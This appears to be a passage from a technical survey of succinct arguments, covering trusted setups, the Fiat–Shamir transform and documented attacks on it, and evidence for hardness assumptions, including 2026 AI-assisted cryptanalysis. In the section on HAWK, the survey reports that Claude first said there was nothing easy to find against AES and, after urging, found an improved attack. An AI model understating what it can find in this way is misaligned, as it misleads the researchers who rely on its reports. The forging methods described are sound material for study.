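Both multiplications are correct exactly when (4X − 2)(X + 2) − (18X − 12) is zero at X = 1 and X = 2, that is, when (X − 1)(X − 2) divides it. The difference is 4(X − 1)(X − 2), so the prover can state the quotient, 4. If the prover claims that the second product is 25 instead of 24, 18X − 12 becomes 19X − 13 and the division leaves a remainder. Whatever number the prover then states as the quotient, the new difference equals that number times (X − 1)(X − 2) at no more than two values of X.

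Before anyone uses the system, a setup procedure picks a random point z and publishes g^z, g^(z²) and so on, where g is an element of a group in which computing z from g^z is hard. From these values the prover can compute g^(4z−2) without learning z. The verifier checks the equation at z using a pairing, a function on certain elliptic curves that lets it multiply two hidden numbers once. A Groth16 proof is three group elements long, however large the circuit.

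Whoever runs the setup must then destroy z, because a prover that knows z = 5 can forge a proof that 2 · 3 · 4 = 25. At X = 5, the difference between the product and the false output line is 44, and (X − 1)(X − 2) is 12, so the prover states the quotient 71, because 12 · 71 = 44 modulo 101. A leaked coin in sum-check spoils only one run, but every proof made with this system uses the same z, and a forged proof looks like any other. A prover that can compute discrete logarithms can calculate z from the published values without a leak.

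The prover must also have built its hidden numbers from the published ones. To enforce this, the setup publishes a second copy of each value with the exponent multiplied by another secret, α, and the verifier requires matching pairs. The soundness proof assumes that the only practical way to make a new matching pair is to combine the published pairs using coefficients the prover knows. Cryptographers call this the knowledge-of-exponent assumption.

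KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, use a similar setup in place of a hash tree. The commitment to a polynomial f is g^f(z). To show that f(a) = y, the prover sends g^q(z), where q(X) = (f(X) − y)/(X − a) is a polynomial only if y is correct. An opening is therefore one group element instead of a path of hashes.

### Lattices, and a comparison

Lattice-based arguments also use algebra, but many of them need no secret. A toy version of a lattice hash takes eight random numbers modulo 101 and maps eight bits to the sum, modulo 101, of the numbers that the bits select. There are 256 inputs and only 101 outputs, so collisions exist. Subtracting one colliding input from the other gives a list of −1s, 0s and 1s that solves a linear equation modulo 101. Real systems use many equations with hundreds of unknowns or more, and finding a solution with small entries then appears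 to be very hard. Because the hash is a sum, the prover can combine many commitments into one, which helps keep proofs short.

| System | Soundness rests on | Proof size | Known exposure to quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian's argument | A collision-resistant hash function | At most about 96 kB in the example above | No efficient attack published; for 256 bits, collision search needs about 2^85 steps in theory instead of 2^128 |
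| Groth16 | Assumptions about groups with pairings, and a destroyed secret | Three group elements, about 200 bytes | Shor's algorithm computes the secret |
| KZG commitments | Assumptions about groups with pairings, and a destroyed secret | One group element per opening, about 50 bytes | Shor's algorithm computes the secret |
| Lattice-based arguments | The difficulty of finding small solutions to linear equations | Typically tens of kilobytes | No efficient attack published |

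Shor's 1994 algorithm computes discrete logarithms efficiently on a large quantum computer. A prover with such a machine could recover z from a setup done years earlier and then prove any statement, even a false one.

### Collisions that nobody knows

The definition of computational soundness covers every prover that runs in time at most T. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that for a fixed hash function such as SHA-256, a very short, fast program exists that prints a collision. There are more strings of up to 256 bits than there are 256-bit hashes, so two of these strings must collide, and the program only has to print them. Nobody knows how to write this program, but the definition still covers it. Taken literally, the claim that no efficient algorithm finds collisions in SHA-256 is therefore false, and an argument built on SHA-256 may fail to meet the definition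 even if nobody will ever be able to cheat.

The usual remedy is to have the verifier draw the hash function at random from a large family, as in the first message of Kilian's protocol, because a short program cannot contain a collision for every function in the family. Rogaway accepts the mathematics but thinks it describes practice poorly, since the designers of SHA-1, an older standard, gave no sign that they had drawn it at random from a family.

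Rogaway's paper instead keeps the fixed function and changes the theorem. The new theorem gives explicit instructions for turning an efficient cheating prover into an efficient collision finder, so anyone who can cheat can also find a collision. Stating only that the prover implies the existence of a collision finder would be trivially true. The algorithm with the table gives such instructions, and it can run the prover without understanding how it works. Rogaway remarks that the means of attack could be a sealed device or a human brain.

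A theorem of this kind does not establish whether cheating is possible, so users also have to rely on the fact that nobody has found a collision despite years of trying. This is good evidence that people cannot find one with present methods, but much weaker evidence that a prover that searches better than any cryptographer cannot.

### Why one-message arguments lack a comparable proof

Micali later removed the interaction by replacing the verifier's coins with the output of a hash function. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) traces the idea to Kilian's argument and the Fiat–Shamir transform. Groth16 also needs only one message after setup. For such arguments, however, a 2011 theorem by Gentry and Wichs rules out the kind of soundness proof that Kilian's protocol has.

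As Chiesa and colleagues summarise the theorem, no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can establish the soundness of succinct non-interactive arguments for NP. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can check whether an attacker has succeeded. Collision resistance is falsifiable because anyone can hash two strings and compare the results. A black-box reduction uses the cheating prover only by running it, as the algorithm with the table does. The theorem applies when the prover may choose its statement after seeing the public parameters, and it assumes that some NP problems are very hard.

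Gentry and Wichs consider an imaginary prover with unlimited computing power that picks false statements that look true and attaches a short fake proof to each. Because the proofs are so short, the prover can choose fakes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from honest proofs of true statements. An efficient program can therefore imitate this prover by picking true statements with their witnesses and proving them honestly.

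Suppose that a reduction could use any cheating prover to break some falsifiable assumption. It would succeed with the unlimited prover, and it would also succeed with the imitation, because it cannot distinguish the two. But the reduction and the imitation are both efficient, so together they would break the assumption without any cheating prover, and the assumption would be false to begin with. This reasoning does not apply to Kilian's argument, because its reduction queries the prover many times about the same root. Together, the answers are as long as the PCP string, and the imitation works only when the fakes are short.

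Designers usually get around the barrier by treating the hash function as ideal or by making an unfalsifiable assumption, such as the knowledge-of-exponent assumption. To refute this assumption, a critic would have to show that an algorithm produces matching pairs without "knowing" the coefficients, which no efficient referee can check. A published collision may at least warn a verifier to stop relying on a hash function, but such a warning is less likely for a knowledge assumption.

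### Rerunning a quantum prover

The soundness proof for Kilian's argument relies on saving the prover's state and restoring it many times. If the prover is a quantum computer, nobody can copy its state, and reading an answer may irreversibly damage that state. The proof then fails even if the hash function withstands quantum attacks.

Before 2021, researchers could record only a few answers from a quantum prover. A lemma by Unruh guarantees that a prover whose answers pass with probability ε gives k passing answers in a row with probability about ε^(2k−1). For ε = 1/2, this probability is 1/8 for two answers but only 2^-199 for 100. The reduction for Kilian's argument needs at least as many answers as the PCP string has entries.

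The repair in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* has two parts. Chiesa and colleagues first require the hash function to be collapsing, which means that a quantum computer holding a superposition of many inputs with the same hash cannot notice when somebody measures which input it is. The reduction can then check whether the verifier would accept and, if so, read the whole answer without further noticeable damage to the prover's state. The check itself still changes the state, so after each run a second procedure turns the damaged state into one that succeeds almost as often as the original. With both parts, the reduction can fill its table, so Kilian's argument is sound against efficient quantum provers for any PCP.

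Collapsing is at least as strong a requirement as collision resistance. Functions that meet it exist if Learning with Errors, a standard lattice problem, is hard for quantum computers. Chiesa and colleagues leave open whether collision resistance against quantum attackers is enough to make Kilian's protocol sound against them. If the protocol were unsound with such a function, one could use the function to build "quantum lightning", a cryptographic object that nobody knows how to construct from well-studied assumptions.

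The repaired state can differ from the original, which matters in other proofs. Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, study running k copies of an argument in parallel. The prover's state might retain a question from an earlier attempt, and the prover could deliberately fail whenever that question came up again. Their reduction asks so many dummy questions that the prover's memory cannot hold them all.

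Running copies in parallel always reduces the error of an interactive proof, but it does not always reduce the error of an argument. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed in 1997 that for every k there is a four-message argument whose error stays the same over k parallel copies, because a cheating prover can use the verifier's messages from one copy to answer in another. This attack works only if the verifier keeps some coins secret. In public-coin arguments such as Kilian's, the error falls exponentially with k, and Huang and Kalai extend this result to quantum provers. Their bound also contains a small term for the chance that the prover breaks the hardness assumption. More copies do not reduce that term, since a prover that can break the assumption in one copy can generally break it in all of them.

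## Replacing the verifier's questions by a hash function

Kilian's argument convinces only the verifier that takes part in it, because a prover and a verifier who cooperate can fake a transcript that supports a false statement. In the example with 101 elements, a prover that knew the first coin would be 5 could claim a false sum, send 57X + 24 and pass. A reader of the transcript cannot tell whether the verifier drew the 5 before or after receiving the polynomial.

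Many applications need a proof that anyone can check at any time. In electronic voting, voters have to show that their encrypted ballots are well formed, and *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) explains that non-interactive proofs let them do this without interacting live with a verifier. On a blockchain, thousands of computers check the same proof. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov point out in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* that a live protocol there would need many rounds of expensive messages and a source of randomness that nobody can bias.

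### The Fiat–Shamir transform

In 1986 Fiat and Shamir proposed computing the verifier's questions with a hash function. Their method works on public-coin protocols, in which the verifier sends nothing but random numbers:

1. The prover writes its first message and hashes it together with the statement.
2. It treats the hash as the verifier's random number and writes its next message accordingly.
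3. It continues in this way, each time hashing the statement and everything written so far, and finally publishes all its messages as one string.

A verifier recomputes the hashes and makes the same checks as in the interactive protocol. In sum-check, for example, r1 is the hash of the formula, the claimed sum and the polynomial g1. If the prover changes g1 to suit r1, the hash gives a different r1.

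*Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) applies the same idea to Kilian's argument. The prover builds a hash tree over its long proof string, hashes the root to determine which places it must open, and publishes the root with the openings. Every computation then has a short certificate. Producing it takes time polynomial in the length of the computation, and checking it takes time polynomial in the logarithm of that length.

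As with any argument, false statements can also have such certificates, so a certificate is convincing only to someone who believes that its producer had limited computing power. Micali imagines finding a valid certificate in the pattern of the sand on a beach. Even that certificate could be convincing, because one could regard the universe as a computer that has run for billions of years, which is too little time to find a certificate for a false statement if the security parameter is large enough.

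This limit on the prover extends what a verifier can check. Interactive proofs with a single prover can prove only statements in PSPACE, but in Micali's system a suitably limited prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in EXP. Micali explains that a powerful prover is both a useful ally and a dangerous enemy, and that a verifier can accept more from an ally known to be too weak to deceive it.

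### Retrying in private

A cheating prover faces no penalty for a failed attempt, as Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov stress in *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*. It can write a first message, compute the hash, discard the message if the result is unfavourable, and write another. In the example with 101 elements, a prover that falsely claims the sum is 4 has 100 possible first lines that agree with the honest one at one point. A live verifier lets it try only one of them, but with a hash function it can try them all. If the outputs behave like random numbers, the chance that at least one line succeeds is about 63%. If none does, the prover can try 100 second-round lines after each first line, so it is practically certain to find a false proof.

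If the error is 2^-60 per challenge, a prover can expect to find a false proof after about 2^60 hash evaluations. A thousand machines that each compute a billion hashes per second would need about two weeks. The same number of attempts would take 37 billion years against a live verifier that answers once per second, and the verifier would notice the first failure.

Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on several software libraries that let a group of parties share the key that signs cryptocurrency payments. To save time, the libraries' designers had used a weakened proof, in which each attempt to prove a false statement succeeded with probability around 2^-32. If the verifier had asked its questions live, the other parties would have caught the attacker at the first failed attempt. Because a hash function supplied the questions instead, the attacker could retry the proof in private until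 it succeeded, and then use a few signatures to recover the key.

Protocols with many rounds can lose far more. Suppose that a protocol asks 128 one-bit questions in turn, and that a cheating prover can prepare for either value of each bit but not both. Against a live verifier, its chance of success is 2^-128. With a hash function, it rewrites its first message until the hash gives the bit it has prepared for, which takes two attempts on average. It then keeps that message and does the same in the next round. The whole false proof takes about 256 hash evaluations. If the prover must instead fix all 128 messages before a single hash determines all the bits, it needs about 2^128 evaluations.

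The transform is therefore safe only if the error is small in every round, a property cryptographers call round-by-round soundness. Sum-check has it, because a prover with a false claim can reach a true one in any given round with probability at most d/|F|. But the field must be larger than for an interactive verifier. With d = 3 and a field of 2^61 − 1 elements, finding a false proof that the verifier accepts takes only about 8 × 10^17 hash evaluations.

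Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, work out the risk for a proof system from Google that combines GKR with hash trees. If ε is the largest error in any round and the hash has κ bits, then a prover that makes T hash evaluations finds a false proof with probability at most

T · ε + 4.5 · T²/2^κ.

The second term covers collisions. For T = 2^60, ε = 2^-128 and a 256-bit hash, the total is about 2^-68. Designers often ask for an error of 2^-128 because finding a lucky challenge then takes about as much work as finding a collision in a 256-bit hash.

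| Error per challenge | Expected hash evaluations | Time at 10^21 hashes per second | Evaluations with quantum search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-60 | 2^60 | A thousandth of a second | About 2^30 |
| 2^-115 | 2^115 | 1.3 million years | About 2^57.5 |
| 2^-128 | 2^128 | 11 billion years | About 2^64 |
| 2^-256 | 2^256 | Over 10^48 years | About 2^128 |

Cascudo and colleagues find that Longfellow reaches 2^-115. The weakest round is the one in which the prover opens 140 columns of a committed table. They suggest strengthening such rounds by "grinding", which requires the prover to find an extra number that makes the hash begin with a given number of zeros. For thirteen zeros, an honest prover would need about 8,000 extra hash evaluations, once. A cheating prover would have to repeat the search for every attempt, raising its expected work from 2^115 to 2^128.

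The last column of the table assumes a large quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm, which finds one favourable input among N in about √N evaluations. The evaluations must run one after another. At a billion per second, 2^64 of them would take 585 years. A million such machines would shorten the search only a thousandfold, to about seven months. To keep the number of evaluations at 2^128, a designer has to reduce the error to 2^-256.

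Grover's algorithm doesn't help a prover against a live verifier, because the prover cannot test its messages against coins that the verifier has not yet tossed. Interaction also allows security proofs against quantum provers without idealising the hash function. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2025) proves such security for interactive arguments built from interactive oracle proofs, provided the commitments meet a collapsing requirement like the one for Kilian's argument.

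### The random oracle model

The counts above assume that the hash function's outputs are as unpredictable as coin tosses. The random oracle model formalizes this assumption by letting all parties, including the cheating prover, query one function chosen at random from all functions with the right input and output lengths. Nobody has a description of the function. *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) proposed designing a protocol and proving it secure in this model, then replacing the oracle with a suitable hash function.

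In the model, each new query returns a fresh random number, which is favourable to a cheating prover with probability at most ε, so the probability that any of T queries returns a favourable number is at most T · ε. The proof needs no hardness assumption, and Micali's theorem limits only the number of queries a cheating prover makes, not its running time. The ability to factor any number or solve any problem in NP would therefore not help the prover.

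But no such function exists in practice. A table of random outputs for all 256-bit inputs would have 2^256 entries, whereas a real hash function is a short program. A prover can study this program for structure and can also build it into other programs.

Canetti and colleagues showed that this second possibility can make a scheme insecure, however good the hash function is. Suppose a party reveals its secret to anyone who sends a message x for which the oracle's answer equals f(x), where f is a fixed hash function. A message almost never meets this condition with a random oracle, but every message meets it if the designers replace the oracle with f.

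Canetti and colleagues show that choosing the hash function at random from a family after the scheme is complete does not prevent this in general. Let f_s be the function in the family with description s. The party now treats the message x as a description, and reveals its secret if the oracle's answer to x equals f_x(x). A random oracle again almost never gives that answer. But if the designers use f_s as the oracle, an attacker can send s, which is public, and the party will reveal its secret. The full construction gives signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every family of hash functions. It uses Micali's certificates so that the party can check the condition quickly even when the functions are slow to compute.

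Canetti and colleagues call these schemes unnatural and do not claim that any published scheme has the same flaw. Barak (2001) and Goldwasser and Kalai (2003) then built interactive protocols that are sound with a live verifier but unsound after the Fiat–Shamir transform, whichever hash function is used.

*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) illustrates these attacks with a toy protocol in the style of Barak's. The prover names a circuit and commits to an input, and the verifier then sends a random number. The verifier accepts if the circuit outputs either the claimed value or the random number. The second condition is harmless with a live verifier, because the circuit and its input are fixed before the number is chosen. Under the Fiat-Shamir transform, the number is the output of a known hash function, which the circuit can compute itself, so the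 prover can get a false claim accepted.

No sensible designer would include such a condition. In 2019 Bartusek and colleagues found a more realistic attack on arguments of Micali's type, but it still needed at least one artificial component. Most cryptographers therefore expected protocols to be safe if they had not been designed to fail.

### An attack on a protocol in use

In 2025 Khovratovich and colleagues broke a standard protocol in this way. The protocol combines GKR with a commitment so that a prover can show that a circuit C outputs y on some secret input w. In the first round, the verifier picks a random point and compares the extensions of the claimed and true outputs at that point. If the claim is false, a live verifier almost certainly picks a point where the two differ.

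Their theorem covers every hash function and every commitment scheme. If the system accepts circuits slightly deeper than one that computes the commitment and then the hash, an efficient prover can produce a circuit, a false claim about its output, and a proof that the verifier always accepts.

In the attack, the prover designs a circuit that computes the point the hash will select and gives a wrong output whose extension agrees with that of the claimed output at that point. After the first round the remaining claim is true, so the prover can finish honestly. This seems circular, because the hash also covers a digest of the circuit, and building the digest into the circuit would change the digest. Khovratovich and colleagues avoid this by supplying the digest through the secret input.

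The attack needs no weakness in the hash function. The prover evaluates the function as any honest user would, without finding a collision or making a lucky guess. An error of 2^-128 gives no protection, because the prover does not have to retry. The prover also needs no unusual computing power, since the false proof takes little more work than an honest one. The verifier will accept a false statement even if every hardness assumption holds. The security proof in the random oracle model does not cover the attack, because no circuit in that model can contain the hash function.

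The attack depends on who writes the circuit. In the basic attack, the prover chooses the circuit after learning which hash function and commitment scheme the verifier will use. A verifier is in this situation when it receives a program from an untrusted searcher along with a proof of the program's output. Circuits that contain the hash function are also common in practice, because many systems prove that they have checked an earlier proof, and checking it involves hashing.

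In a second theorem, Khovratovich and colleagues show how to rewrite almost any circuit so that it computes the same function but has a false proof for an input and output of the attacker's choice. A user could therefore verify the function on every input and still be deceived. The paper also describes attacks on fixed circuits that do not depend on the hash function, such as a circuit that runs any program it receives as input. These attacks are less practical because they need either a very deep circuit or further assumptions about the commitment.

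### Keeping the hash out of the circuit's reach

Khovratovich and colleagues recommend that a system accept only circuits that cannot compute its hash function. To ensure this, designers can make the hash function deeper, or make the circuits shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. Polyhedra, which develops the Expander system, introduced such mitigations after hearing of the attack. Nobody has broken a system with these countermeasures, but it is not known whether such systems are secure.

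Arnon and Yogev consider the restriction highly impractical for general use, because designers make hash functions small and fast while proof systems have to handle large circuits. They propose a modified transform in which the prover must solve a puzzle before it learns the challenge. The puzzle depends on the messages so far and takes more work to solve than the circuit takes to evaluate. The hash then covers the solution as well. The verifier only has to check the solution, which is quick, but a circuit would have to solve the puzzle to compute its own challenge.

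This transform is provably secure in a model where circuits can also query the random oracle. The known attacks on the ordinary transform work in that model, so the proof rules them out against this one. But the proof covers only protocols with three messages, and it does not exclude attacks that use a real hash function's code in some new way.

Longfellow is easier to protect because it serves one specific computation. According to Cascudo and colleagues, its designers chose a hash function with more depth and more gates than the circuit Longfellow verifies. They also append a long run of zeros to the hash input, which makes the hash even harder for a circuit to compute.

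### Statements that a program generates

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement. Users of these systems write a computation as a program, and software converts it into a long list of equations for the proof system to check. If the hash covers only the program, and the conversion is flexible enough, a prover that controls the program can make it generate equations that fit an existing proof.

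The weakness affects any protocol in which a cheating prover can prepare an acceptable transcript before the statement is fixed. Sum-check is one such protocol, because the honest messages in the example with 101 elements also fit polynomials with other sums. Fenzi shows that variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable.

Fenzi's remedy is to compute the first challenge from the generated equations instead of from the program. The paper proves that the system is then as sound as it would be if the user had supplied the equations directly, so generating them adds no extra danger. The proof does not establish that the transform is sound for equations supplied directly, so that still has to be shown or assumed.

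Programmers sometimes leave the statement out of the hash altogether, which makes cheating easier still, because the prover can compute all the challenges first and then choose part of the statement to fit them. Nguyen and colleagues list the voting systems Helios and sVote among those affected, along with implementations of PLONK, Bulletproofs and several other proof systems. Leaving out some of the prover's messages is just as harmful. SnarkJS, a toolkit used by nearly 5,400 GitHub projects, had this fault from May 2021 to May 2023. In a September 2023 audit, Ciobotaru and colleagues found a similar fault in a verifier that computed its last challenge without hashing two of the prover's messages. A prover could have forged a proof of any statement, and the maintainers issued a fix the next month. The correct practice is to hash the full statement and all of the prover's earlier messages.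 *VRMaaS* (2026) is a system for proving that a service ran the reward model it declared (a model that scores outputs during AI training). It hashes the full public statement and a commitment to the model's weights before it computes any challenge.

### Where the transform is on firmer ground

A proof in the random oracle model rules out every attack that uses the hash function only by querying it. *Secrecy and Verifiability* calls such proofs strong evidence of security, though not a guarantee for a concrete hash function. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 both require the prover to control a sufficiently expressive circuit or program.

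Khovratovich and colleagues think that their attack does not apply to GKR when the circuit is fixed and very simple, such as one that only multiplies a long list of numbers. Such a circuit has a standard form, so the prover cannot hide a computation of the hash in it. The original use of the transform was similarly narrow. Fiat and Shamir used it to turn identification protocols into digital signatures, and these protocols concern one specific mathematical problem rather than arbitrary programs.

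For some protocols, researchers have replaced the random oracle with a real hash function and proved the result sound. In sum-check, once the claim and the prover's message are fixed, at most d bad challenges let a false message go undetected. The hash function therefore only has to ensure that nobody can find a false message that hashes to one of its own bad challenges. Canetti and colleagues named this property correlation intractability. They proved that no family of functions has it for every relation between inputs and outputs, but a family can have it for the relation that a protocol needs.

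Kalai, Rothblum and Rothblum gave the first construction of this kind in 2017, under strong assumptions about program obfuscation. Later constructions need only standard assumptions, such as the hardness of Learning with Errors. They mostly cover deterministic computations, where the prover has no secret input to choose. Gentry and Wichs's theorem is an obstacle to extending them to all of NP. The method also does not directly apply to Kilian's argument, because a prover that can find collisions may have an acceptable answer to every challenge, so there is no small set of bad challenges to avoid. Arnon and Yogev write that the provable constructions are often too slow for practical use.

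A formal proof that the interactive protocol is sound does not establish that the Fiat–Shamir version is sound. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* excludes that version from its theorem and leaves open whether the challenges that the software derives from the hash are uniform and independent. Even with a provably suitable hash function, sum-check becomes an argument, and a prover that can solve the underlying lattice problem may be able to find a message that produces a favourable challenge.

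## How well hardness assumptions have held up

Every argument assumes that the prover cannot solve a particular problem in the time it has. Nobody has proved this for any problem in use, and a proof that some family of hash functions resists collisions would also prove that P and NP differ. Users therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and AI systems tested much of that evidence in 2026.

### What supports a hardness assumption

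Most of the evidence for a hardness assumption is that skilled people have tried to solve the problem and failed. For a hash function such as SHA-256, there is little other evidence. By 2024, researchers could produce collisions for a version of SHA-256 reduced to 31 of its 64 steps, and the remaining 33 steps give a rough idea of the safety margin.

Failed attempts to break a hardness assumption are stronger evidence for it if they would probably have found any attack that existed. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 10% belief that a practical attack exists. If researchers would have found any such attack with probability 90%, their failure lowers that belief to about 1%. If they would have found it with probability only 20%, because it needs ideas they rarely try, their failure lowers the belief only to about 8%. A prover that can find any existing attack will succeed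 with whatever probability remains. Both figures are far above the soundness errors of 2^-40 or 2^-128 that designers aim for, and extra rounds don't reduce them.

Experts' forecasts rest on the same kind of record. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed several strong assumptions, including a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He thought that nobody could be completely confident in them, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, a forecast that held for ten years.

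Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes how such a record can mislead. One of the problems is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. In 2018 de Grey raised the lower bound from four to five with a graph of 1,581 vertices. On hearing that OpenAI had raised it to six, Gasarch assumed that a clever search had found a larger graph, but the proof took an entirely different approach. Years of searching for graphs had given little evidence of how hard the problem was by other methods.

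Reductions between problems also support hardness assumptions, but they leave open how hard the underlying problem is, as Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. Ajtai found an unusually strong reduction for lattices in 1996. Anyone who can find small solutions to random lattice equations can also find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a related size. The random instances therefore can't be easy unless finding such vectors is easy in every lattice, but the reduction gives no protection against a prover that has a good method for all lattices.

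Reductions also concentrate risk, because one discovery can undermine everything that depends on the same problem, and they can turn an attack on one problem into an attack on another, as happened with elliptic curves in October 2026.

### SHA-1 and SIKE

SHA-1, which dates from 1995, produces 160-bit hashes, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 evaluations. In 2005 Wang, Yin and Yu gave the first serious warning by describing an attack that needed about 2^69. Users then had twelve years before Stevens and colleagues produced the first actual collision in 2017, with about 2^63 evaluations. In 2020, for about $75,000, Leurent and Peyrin produced a more flexible kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two colliding files begins.

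SIKE, a key-exchange scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, was broken with almost no warning. The underlying problem had resisted attack since 2011, and in July 2022 the US standards institute NIST advanced the scheme to a fourth round of evaluation. Later that month Castryck and Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on one processor core. The attack relied on a theorem that Kani had published in 1997, before the scheme existed, so the eleven years of failed attacks had mainly shown that cryptographers were not looking in that part of geometry.

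### HAWK, and smaller gains against hash functions

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a later NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For HAWK-256, the smallest size, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The researcher who supervised the work was not a lattice expert and mostly helped with project management.

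HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices are the same up to a rotation. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit a faster attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one until Mythos did. The attack still takes exponential time, and larger keys remain infeasible to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but would remove much of HAWK's advantage over its competitors. The attack doesn't work against other lattice schemes.

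Mythos made much less progress against hash functions. Anthropic reports gains of less than a factor of ten against SHA-1 and against Poseidon. Many proof systems use Poseidon because it consists of additions and multiplications in a finite field, so proving that a hash was computed correctly takes relatively little computation. A tenfold gain removes about 3.3 bits of security, so a collision search that took 2^128 steps would still take about 2^124.7.

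A failed search by an AI model is also weak evidence unless we know how hard the model tried. When the researchers first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher, it reported that there was nothing easy to find. After a few messages urging it to look for new ideas, it found an attack on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still wholly impractical. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

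A system can also fail without anyone breaking the assumption it is built on. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to generate many possible attacks and tested each one with exact calculations. Eight published constructions failed at parameters or claims their designers had stated. One was a lattice-based commitment that opens to every message with probability 1, so a prover using it could change any committed value. The agents did not solve the underlying hard problem in any of the eight cases. They succeeded because the designers had used the problem in a way that left the system exposed.

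### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The attacks on SHA-1 and SIKE were practical because they produced a SHA-1 collision and a SIKE key at sizes that people used or planned to use. An asymptotic result shows only that the best algorithm's running time grows more slowly with problem size than people believed. That algorithm may be no faster than earlier ones at any size that a computer can store.

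The most prominent example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three literals per clause has a solution. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps. Refuting it would require an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n.

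OpenAI and Anthropic published two such algorithms within six hours of each other on 26 and 27 October 2026. Both algorithms also count the solutions, and both companies released Lean proofs. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. A month later, Mazor and Pass published an elementary 18-page proof. They credit the main ideas to themselves and describe ChatGPT as invaluable for exploring and formalising those ideas (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

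These algorithms don't help anyone solve a formula that exists. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the running time of Anthropic's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n / √log n). With a million variables and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent would be about 0.97n, while the best earlier algorithms need about 2^(0.39n) steps. With that constant, the new bound would beat them only for formulas with more than 2^500 variables, and the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The actual constants are worse, and the paper estimates that no algorithm of this design improves on earlier ones for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment whenever the formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

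A SHA-256 collision can be written as a formula with perhaps a hundred thousand variables, so a prover gains nothing by running these algorithms on it. No argument in common use assumes ETH. It was used mainly in complexity theory, where hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds depended on it, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They propose to rebuild these bounds on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0.

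Most of Goldreich and Håstad's limit on short interactive proofs also holds under the weaker hypothesis. It still rules out proofs of √n bits, and the only proofs it no longer rules out are those slightly shorter than n bits.

### Why none of this is a proof that P = NP

P would equal NP only if 3-SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm, and the new algorithms are far slower than polynomial time. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) correctly says that refuting ETH does not prove that P equals NP.

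If P equaled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast, every argument would fail, because the prover could quickly find anything that can be quickly checked, including hash collisions, discrete logarithms and small solutions to lattice equations. But a polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to use. One that takes n^100 steps would need 2^800 steps for n = 256, far more than the 2^128 of an ordinary collision search.

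A proof that P and NP differ would give equally little practical assurance. It would show that some instances of NP problems are hard for large n, but it would imply nothing about SHA-256, which has one fixed size.

### Elliptic curves

The refutations of ETH quickly led to results on the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves. Arguments do use this problem, and its hardness protects the setup secret z of Groth16 and KZG commitments. The best general method for a curve over a b-bit prime field takes about 2^(b/2) steps, or about 2^128 for the widely used curve P-256.

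Three preprints gave subexponential algorithms in the month after the refutations:

- Akshima, Kiltz and others, in a version dated 29 October, use randomness and build on the solution-counting method from OpenAI's refutation.
- Kaarelson, in a version dated 1 November, also uses randomness but builds on Anthropic's method.
- Liu, Zhang and Ren, on 24 November, removed the randomness. Their algorithm still assumes a construction from OpenAI's work.

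The relations between them come from Kanno's *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, which checks the third preprint against its sources. Translating the discrete logarithm directly into a formula would not have been enough, because the formula has far more than b variables and the older method needs only 2^(b/2) steps.

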